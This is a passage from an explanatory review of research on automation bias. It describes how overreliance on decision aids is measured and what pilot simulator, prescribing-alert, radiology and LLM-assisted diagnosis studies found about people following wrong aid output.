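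How serious overreliance looks depends on the comparison. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice were about five points less accurate than people who did not. But when people first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice, they gave up the correct answer 20% of the time. The five-point figure is smaller because it also includes cases in which the person would have been wrong without the advice.

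### Planting errors

An aid that is right 99% of the time makes too few errors for a practical test, so testers often plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among its outputs to see whether people catch them. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, the seeded errors in draft briefs included transposed digits, figures from an earlier period and figures belonging to another company. Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians who reviewed them caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and a similar share of the omissions.

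If seeded errors are much more common than real ones, people may become warier than they are at work, and the test will then understate their overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews for their experiment so that it was wrong in half of them. This gave them many informative cases, but it also made the AI wrong far more often than it normally was. The AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* checked more figures when their instructions stated a higher error rate, and people who keep finding errors may well do the same. An organisation can reduce this problem by spreading a few seeded errors over several weeks of ordinary work and pooling the results. Someone must then remove any seeded errors that reviewers miss before those errors do harm.

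Seeded errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI review tools, and acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with real ones. If an organisation has recorded the aid's real mistakes, it is safer to reuse those.

A test of human reviewers needs to measure false alarms, meaning correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. Litvak did not measure them. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of the seeded errors, but one rejects 5% of the correct outputs and the other rejects 50%. Only the first can tell errors from correct outputs reasonably well. Peh and colleagues analyse checking tasks with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to recognise errors from a general readiness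 to report them.

The override rate from daily work cannot measure overreliance on its own, because a low rate may mean either that the aid is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

People's reports of how much they trust or rely on an aid predict their behavior poorly, though they are much easier to collect than behavioral measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but their reports explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even a perfect measure of how often people follow advice would not show whether they follow it when it is wrong.

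In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations changed people's behaviour while their trust stayed about the same. RAIR rose from 30% without explanations to 39% with them, and average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them. Someone who had only used the trust questionnaire would have concluded that explanations made no difference.

People are also poor judges of their own AI literacy. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their AI literacy with their test scores, and found a correlation of only 0.055. All three studies came from the same research programme and tested knowledge about AI, not the ability to catch its errors. Still, the result gives employers no reason to accept self-ratings in place of a test.

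### Problems that the aid does not flag

The two-answer test works best for errors of commission, where the aid gives an answer that people can accept or reject. In errors of omission, the aid fails to flag a problem, and people may not realise that there is a decision to make. A tester can measure these errors by comparing people with and without the aid, as Skitka did, or by deleting something from the aid's output and seeing whether anyone notices. Deletions can be especially hard to find. In Litvak's test of 100 planted errors, the seven that every AI tool missed were all cases where Litvak had removed information from the papers.

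A missed problem does not by itself show complacency, as Moray and Inagaki argued, so the tester also needs a log of what people checked and when, such as which files they opened or which instruments they looked at. If a clerk opened only 10 of 60 invoices worth checking, the clerk checked too little, but if the clerk opened all 60 and still missed the errors, more checking of the same kind will not help much.

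In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers caught none of the seeded errors when they could look up no figures, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. They missed errors only in figures they had not looked up. A log of lookups can therefore help identify errors that were missed because nobody checked the figure. This inference is less safe with people, who may open a file without reading it.

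### What reviews of the measures found

Researchers do not agree on how to calculate an overreliance rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Ten of them counted every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person was initially wrong. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which counts only cases where the person was initially right. The clerk's overreliance rate is 55% by the broader definition (22 of 40) and 40% by the narrower one. Comparing rates from different studies therefore requires checking each study's denominator.

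The review also found that 20 of the 22 studies used participants without relevant expertise and seven used simulated AI instead of a working system. Few tracked how reliance changed over time. An organisation can borrow these studies' methods, but it has little reason to expect the same rates of overreliance among its own staff.

Campagner and colleagues try to measure reliance when the person and the AI initially agree by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice. They count a rise in confidence as appropriate reliance if both are right, and a fall as appropriate if both are wrong. This uses information that the two-answer test discards. But it gives a small change in confidence the same weight as a change of decision, even though a clerk who becomes less confident but still approves a bad invoice has not stopped the error.

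Most of these measures assume that an answer is either right or wrong, which suits a diagnosis better than a report or a computer program. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of reliance for open-ended work. To validate it, the researchers gave 40 people programming tasks with a time limit of either one hour or four, assuming that people rely more on AI when they are short of time. Such a score can indicate how much someone relied on AI, but someone still has to identify the AI's mistakes to find out whether the person accepted them. Verí found no validated test of whether an individual can properly supervise AI agents that carry out tasks themselves, which includes limiting the agents' permissions and checking that they have really finished the work.

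## What studies of pilots and flight simulators found

In a flight simulator, an experimenter can make an aid fail at a chosen moment while the other instruments stay correct, and can present the same event to people who have no aid. This makes simulators well suited to measuring overreliance, and the idea of automation bias came largely from such experiments.

### The students' flight task

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported the joystick experiment with 80 students, which built on several years of simulator studies by the same group. The experiment tested whether people would miss the same events without an aid. Each student flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They had to press a button when a gauge went into its red zone, when three gauges did so at once, or when the plane passed a marked point on the map. If a student didn't respond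 to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds, leaving no trace of the missed event.

The aided students finished about five points ahead out of 100, but that total combines a gain and a loss. Skitka's NASA report gives the average number of correct responses for all 100 events and for the 88 that the aid handled correctly, and subtraction gives the other 12:

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
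|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 12 that the aid missed or got wrong | 11.83 | 5.64 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on those 12 events. They would have been better off without it if an error on one of the 12 events was more than 1.8 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary event.

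The total is also a poor measure of how well people catch failures. If students behaved the same way with an aid that failed on only one event in 100, then by the same arithmetic they would score about 12 points higher than the unaided students, but would still get about half of the aid's failures wrong.

The loss of six responses is probably an upper estimate. Students without the aid could not follow a wrong instruction, and the totals are consistent with their having been credited with all six events in which the aid gave one. The six events that the aid failed to announce provide a fairer comparison, because neither group received a prompt and any button press counted as noticing.

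Skitka and colleagues write in the abstract of their journal article that people without the aid outperformed people with it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the total score in the NASA report.

The aid also did not free the students to do anything else better. They kept the moving target centred no more accurately than the unaided students did, and they found the session just as difficult. An organisation that buys an aid so that its staff can concentrate on other work should check that it has that effect.

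### Wrong engines and false fire warnings

Professional pilots made similar errors. Skipped checklist items had contributed to several accidents, and one proposed remedy was an electronic checklist that tracks skipped items. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, warned that such systems might solve some problems but create others. In their simulation, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine.

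Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down the healthy engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. The automated checklist therefore does not account for all the errors of the pilots who had it, but it led about two-thirds of those who would otherwise have decided correctly to make the wrong decision.

To find out whether those pilots had overlooked the engine instruments or had read them and believed the checklist anyway, Skitka gave 70 students a written version of the problem. A computer warning indicated that one engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly followed whichever was more reliable, and on average favoured neither. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator follow wrong instructions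 because they don't check the other instruments, not because they check them and discount what they see.

That conclusion is plausible for the students, but the written test is weak evidence about pilots. It gave the students both readings and their exact reliability, with no time pressure or other tasks. A pilot with a damaged engine has to find the readings and isn't told exactly how reliable each one is. The test does suggest that people can sensibly weigh an aid against contrary evidence when they are shown both.

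In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the old dials. The pilots flew scenarios with automation failures, including a false engine-fire warning. Some pilots later "remembered" cues that would be expected in a real fire but had never appeared. Pilots who recall other signs of a fire may believe they checked the warning before acting on it. Interviews are therefore a poor substitute for recordings, both in experiments and after accidents.

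It is also hard to decide whether a pilot who acts on a false fire warning has made a mistake. Ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft, whereas shutting down a healthy engine usually means flying to the nearest suitable airport on the other one. A well-informed pilot might therefore act on a fire warning despite some doubt. A pilot who had time to check the other engine readings and did not is more open to criticism.

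The researchers also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they performed and how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. Similarly, Skitka's students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds.

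The experiment doesn't show that airlines could get pilots to check more by making them feel responsible. The researchers found the link between the two in an analysis after the fact. Careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, or pilots who had just caught a failure may have felt more responsible when someone asked. The one part of the experiment that deliberately changed accountability showed no clear benefit.

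### A poor route through a storm

The engine experiments tested short decisions with a right answer. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied a longer one, in which a pilot already in the air has to find a new route around bad weather. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each used one of three versions of a planning program:

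- With the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times.
- With the request version, they could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain.
- With the automatic version, the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

Ten pilots used each version, and all worked through the same four cases. In one case, on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the automatic suggestion was deliberately poor. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it proposed passing between two severe thunderstorms that might well merge. One pilot using the sketching version chose that route, compared with three using the request version and four using the automatic version.

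Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, say of this result that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one. If the sketching and automatic versions had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still have appeared about 30% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of four in ten is about 17% to 69%.

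Another case gives much firmer evidence that a computer's suggestions influence the routes pilots choose. All 30 pilots flew north of a storm. In each of the groups that could get a route from the computer, nine out of ten pilots took the one it proposed. Only two out of ten chose that route in the group that had to sketch their own, and most of that group stayed farther from the storm. Every route in this case was reasonable, so taking the computer's suggestion was not an error.

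Layton and colleagues explained the difference using recordings of the pilots thinking aloud. Pilots who sketched a route had to choose each leg. At one point they had to zoom in to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north, and the map then showed how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Several pilots wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. The researchers had not predicted that the sketchers would choose a safer route in this case.

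The pilots who accepted the poor route to San Antonio did more than obey the computer. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out routes on different sides of the weather, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew the better western route but rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end. They then accepted the computer's eastern route without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

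A log of what these pilots looked at would have shown plenty of checking and might have satisfied a supervisor. Layton and colleagues therefore called overreliance a "rather shallow" label for what happened. The label describes the outcome well enough, but a designer can't tell from it what to change. The researchers suggested having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare the two. They warned, however, that pilots might then overlook a better route that the computer had missed.

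Making pilots sketch their own routes kept more of them off a bad route in one case, but the computer's suggestions helped in another. In that case a storm lay across the route, with tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as the computer suggested. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds.

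Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, added 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground. They concluded that a recommendation shown early, while people are still working on the problem, can change how they understand the situation as well as which solution they choose. If so, someone asked to approve a finished plan may be unable to judge it independently.

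### Advice about ice

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is may make things worse. A decision aid can show where the ice has formed (a status display) or tell the pilot what to do (a command display).

Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated landing approaches, nine with each kind of display and nine with neither. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those without one. Wrong commands and wrong information about unfamiliar icing conditions were particularly harmful.

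With a status display, pilots have to work out the response themselves, which gives them a chance to notice that something doesn't fit. This also takes time, and they may have little of it close to the ground. The result favours status displays when the aid is fallible and the pilot can work out the response, but an almost perfect aid might save more aircraft by giving commands.

In another simulator experiment, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of the system's confidence. The pilots with the display had fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better. A good confidence display can help a pilot see which approaches to worry about, which is impossible from an overall reliability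 figure. But the displayed confidence has to fall when the system is wrong, and the flight planner that treated forecasts as certain would presumably have shown high confidence in the route between the thunderstorms.

### From the simulator to the cockpit

The error rates from these experiments don't show how often airline crews miss failures. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, which is far too often for a warning system on an airliner. As with seeded errors, frequent failures may make people warier, so crews whose equipment almost never fails may catch a smaller share of its errors. Other differences tend to make pilots catch more, because they are trained and could lose their licence or their life by missing a failure, whereas a student loses nothing by missing a gauge.

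Pilots know that simulator sessions are designed to present them with problems, so they may watch for trouble more closely than they would on a routine flight. They may also act on a warning more readily, because shutting down an engine needlessly in a simulator has no real consequences. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

The comparisons between designs are more useful than the rates. Pilots with different versions of the flight planner all knew they were in an experiment and faced the same weather, so neither fact can explain why most sketchers chose a different route around the northern storm. The same reasoning applies to the comparison between status and command displays. But with only nine or ten pilots in a group, a design can look better by chance, so a company choosing a cockpit display should repeat the comparison with its own crews.

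Layton and colleagues saw no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience, although with groups of ten, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Many of these experiments tested people alone, whereas most airliners have two pilots. When Skitka tested pairs of students, they made about as many errors as individuals.

Checking was easier in the experiments than it sometimes is in flight. The gauges in Skitka's study were always right, and the students knew it. In a real aircraft, a warning and the instrument that seems to confirm it may depend on the same sensor, so a pilot can check carefully and still be wrong. Applying these results to a particular cockpit therefore requires knowing which instruments are independent of the aid.

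An airline could get its own figure by staging one failure of the aid per crew in the simulator sessions its pilots already attend. It would have to vary the failure from month to month because crews talk to each other.

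## What studies of clinicians found

In experiments with clinicians, as in those with pilots, researchers make an aid fail and count how many people follow it. Many of these experiments find that wrong output misleads doctors. Medicine also has large randomised trials with real patients, which the cockpit studies lack, and the best of these finds that AI support helps doctors detect more disease.

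### Prescribing with alerts that fail

Software that checks prescriptions can fail to warn about a dangerous medicine or warn about a safe one. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both failures with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Every patient's list of medicines included one that a doctor should not have prescribed, and students could check a standard drug reference on the screen.

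For three patients, the software gave no alerts, and the researchers advised students to use the drug reference to look for errors. For another three, it gave an alert about the dangerous medicine. For the last three, it missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the reference.

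| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios analysed | 324 | 338 | 356 |
| Dangerous prescription missed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe medicine withheld | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| All prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Correct alerts cut the total number of prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised it by 86.6%. These percentages compare raw counts from unequal numbers of scenarios, because the researchers excluded scenarios in which a planned interruption did not occur. Errors per scenario fell by about 60% with correct alerts and rose by about 70% with incorrect ones.

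Lyell and colleagues also write that students missed 28.7% more errors when the alerts failed to appear. The increase was 28.7 percentage points, from 49.1% to 77.8%, or 58% in relative terms. Errors of commission, in which students withheld a safe medicine because of a false alert, rose from 7.4% to 64.3%.

Students caught 50.9% of the dangerous prescriptions without the alert software, but only 22.2% when the software was on and failed to flag them. The missing alerts therefore led them to miss more than half of the prescriptions they would otherwise have caught, although the drug reference was just as easy to open.

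The students had good reason to be careful, since the software was wrong about half of the patients for whom it was switched on. The patients were fictional, however, and most students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair. Experienced prescribers might recognise more of the errors without looking anything up.

Students also overrode some correct alerts, often because the patient was already taking the medicine or because the medicine suited the condition they were treating. Part of their difficulty was therefore telling correct alerts from incorrect ones.

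Neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines significantly changed automation bias. This is weak evidence that complexity doesn't matter, because the long lists were probably not much harder. Students without alerts missed 48.3% of errors on the long lists and 45.8% on the short ones.

### Heart traces, scans and tissue samples

Doctors can check a drug alert against a drug reference, but their own reading is often the only immediate check on a computer's reading of a scan or heart trace.

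*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm and prevent clots. The result is more worrying than a laboratory score because these were real treatment decisions. The study does not show how many of the errors the computer caused, because some doctors might have misread the same traces without it.

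Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms can mislead readers by leaving a cancer unmarked. Lyell and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues as early evidence of such errors of omission. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports a later study of a commercial AI tool and ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without the tool, then the same cases with it six weeks later. The tool missed the cancer in 14 of these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) on those 14 cases fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

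Even among 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared more with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). The tool's low suspicion scores may have reassured them. In one normal case, its marks carried scores of 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly reported a suspicious area fell from six without the tool to two with it.

Alternatively, the readers may have been generally less inclined to report anything suspicious the second time. They would then have detected fewer cancers and cleared a larger share of healthy women. Since every reader worked without the tool first, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the order.

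*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested wrong suggestions instead of missing ones. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

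| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. But nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the differences in accuracy after right and wrong suggestions combine the help from right ones with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own, for example, wrong suggestions account for only 40 points of their 60-point difference.

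*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Where the AI marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected these readers better than it did Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists, but nine readers are too few to show how well it protects others.

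As Zwaan and colleagues objected, none of these studies can show that doctors defer to machines in particular. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment that tested this, in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. This supports Zwaan and colleagues' objection, though a hospital still has reason to worry more about the AI, because a faulty program can give the same bad advice in every department that uses it.

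Doctors do not always follow an AI so readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with a working AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the image above or below 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. Below that level, a genetic test can miss a mutation.

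In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone ended up, like the AI, on the wrong side of the threshold that decides whether a sample is suitable. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone ended up, like the AI, on the right side. These reversals did slightly more harm than good at that threshold, even though the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, or from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds per image.

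The 7% is a share of all estimates, so the overreliance rate would be higher. But some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened anyway. An expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give one estimate above 25% and one below, and the study had no group that made both estimates without the AI to measure how often this happens.

These reversals happened 19 times with the ten-second limit and 19 times without it. But the estimates in those cases were an average of 27.8 points from the truth with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it.

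### How an aid can help overall and still mislead people

The best evidence that AI support helps comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

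With AI, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings, compared with 1.76 without it. These cancers include ones that screening missed, so the rate would be expected to rise if automation bias did more harm than the AI did good. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an increase.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The trial is strong evidence that the radiologists found more cancers with AI. However, some of these extra cancers may never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths, so it does not yet show that fewer women will die.

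Nor does it show that the radiologists were free of automation bias. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the software marks 90 of the cancers. Radiologists working alone would find 70% of both the marked and the unmarked ones. With the software, they find 80% of the marked cancers but only 40% of the unmarked ones:

| | Cancers | Found without the software | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 90 | 63 | 72 |
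| Not marked | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 76 |

The software helps radiologists find six more cancers overall, even though it makes them much worse at finding the ones it misses. In general, an aid reduces the number of missed problems when

*share flagged × gain in detection when flagged > share not flagged × loss in detection when not flagged*

In this example, software that marks 75% of cancers leaves the number missed unchanged. For Lyell and colleagues' students, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 41%, because a correct alert raised their detection of dangerous prescriptions by 40.8 percentage points and a missing alert lowered it by 28.7. Software that flagged more than about 41% of dangerous prescriptions would have reduced the number they missed.

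That figure leaves out the harm from false alerts, which made students withhold many safe medicines. It also holds only if people behave the same way however reliable the aid is. If they check less as the aid improves, the loss from each missing alert will grow, though there will be fewer missing alerts.

The formula also explains why experiments and trials can seem to contradict each other. Taib and colleagues chose cases so that the tool missed 14 of 40 cancers, a far higher share than it would normally miss in practice. In a large trial, the tool fails about as often as it does in practice, but the overall result can hide the harm from those failures, as the total score did in Skitka's experiment.

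AI aids could both help and hurt clinicians' accuracy by shifting their attention. The Radiological Society of North America's summary *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate overall with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI has flagged the right place, but a cancer elsewhere gets less attention.

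Taib and colleagues' readers also looked slightly less at cases with cancers that the tool had missed, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain why they detected only about half as many of those cancers, so they may also have looked at some and dismissed them.

An aid that interprets text can also improve some readings and worsen others. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (2026), junior physicians used a language model to classify deposits in neck arteries from written scan reports. With the model, they made their most common error in 21 readings, down from 88. But in 33 of 800 readings, they were right without the model and wrong with it, mostly where the category was borderline or the report was ambiguous. A reviewer with limited time could focus on such cases.

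The patients harmed by an aid are usually not the ones it helps. In the example of 100 cancers, at least three women have a cancer that radiologists miss with the software but would have found without it. If the software tends to miss a particular kind of cancer, the harm will fall mainly on women with that kind. Clinicians who are used to an aid may also perform worse when it is switched off. A Polish study found that after endoscopists had begun using AI routinely, they detected fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before.

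### Diagnostic advice from language models

A doctor can usually check a mark on a scan by looking at one place again, but checking a diagnosis from a language model may mean working through the whole case, which is close to the task Bainbridge considered impossible. Sánchez suggests that this difference could explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

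In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. Median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have rejected its correct answers or asked it the wrong questions, so underreliance could have been as much of a problem as overreliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

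*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

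Physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained errors in three cases averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given the flawed advice also had a correct top diagnosis in fewer cases, 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points, which is a large effect given that the physicians could have ignored the advice.

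The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training could still be misled by wrong advice. It does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Nor does it show that the flawed advice left physicians worse off than having no AI, because no group worked without AI. If these physicians would have scored 70% alone, even the flawed set of recommendations helped them on average, but if they would have scored 80%, it harmed them.

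Qazi and colleagues then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

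This result is encouraging, although the true benefit could be quite small. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial cannot show which helped. The ratings seem more likely to have helped, because they showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, as the confidence display did for pilots using the icing aid.

The ratings come from other AIs, so they can only help if those AIs detect the error. Errors that researchers insert into one model's advice may be easier for other models to detect than errors that all the models tend to make. A hospital considering such a system should therefore test it on both real mistakes and correct advice from its own model.

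Other evidence suggests that experienced doctors can resist wrong advice from a language model. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the AI noticeably more. Together with Qazi and colleagues' results, this suggests that susceptibility to bad advice depends heavily on the cases and the doctors.

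Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments without question. They trained a classifier to distinguish clinical notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and it did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a physician could still accept an occasional wrong assessment, which is what matters for overreliance, without making the notes as a whole look different.

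### When patients' outcomes contradict the aid

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who follow wrong advice learn from the results. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

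| | Drug works | Drug does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Patients treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Patients treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating (out of 100) | 50 | 0 |

When the drug worked, physicians withheld it from many patients it would have helped. If they had treated the "less sensitive" patients as often as the others, about five more of those 30 patients would have recovered per physician.

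The drug did not work for the 30 "less sensitive" patients, about 70% of whom could be expected to recover with or without it. The average physician treated about 11 of them and left 19 untreated, which provided clear evidence that the drug had no effect. Physicians still rated its effectiveness for these patients at 47 out of 100.

The AI's labels can't account for all of this, because even without a computer's advice, people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The effect of the labels is the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two kinds of patients. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in members of the public with a classification that they did not attribute to an AI, so the labels may matter more than their source.

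Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable at first. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to. This is a fair defence of their early decisions but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

The AI's error would be harder to spot with real patients, because doctors may wait months to see an outcome and patients differ in many other ways. Following the aid also limits what a doctor can learn about it, because a doctor who withholds a drug on its advice never sees whether the drug would have worked.

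Clinicians may not learn from their own experience that an aid is very poor. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays in 2021 found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, but measuring how often the program failed required the outcomes of thousands of patients, including those for whom it gave no alert.

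## What studies of people using language models found

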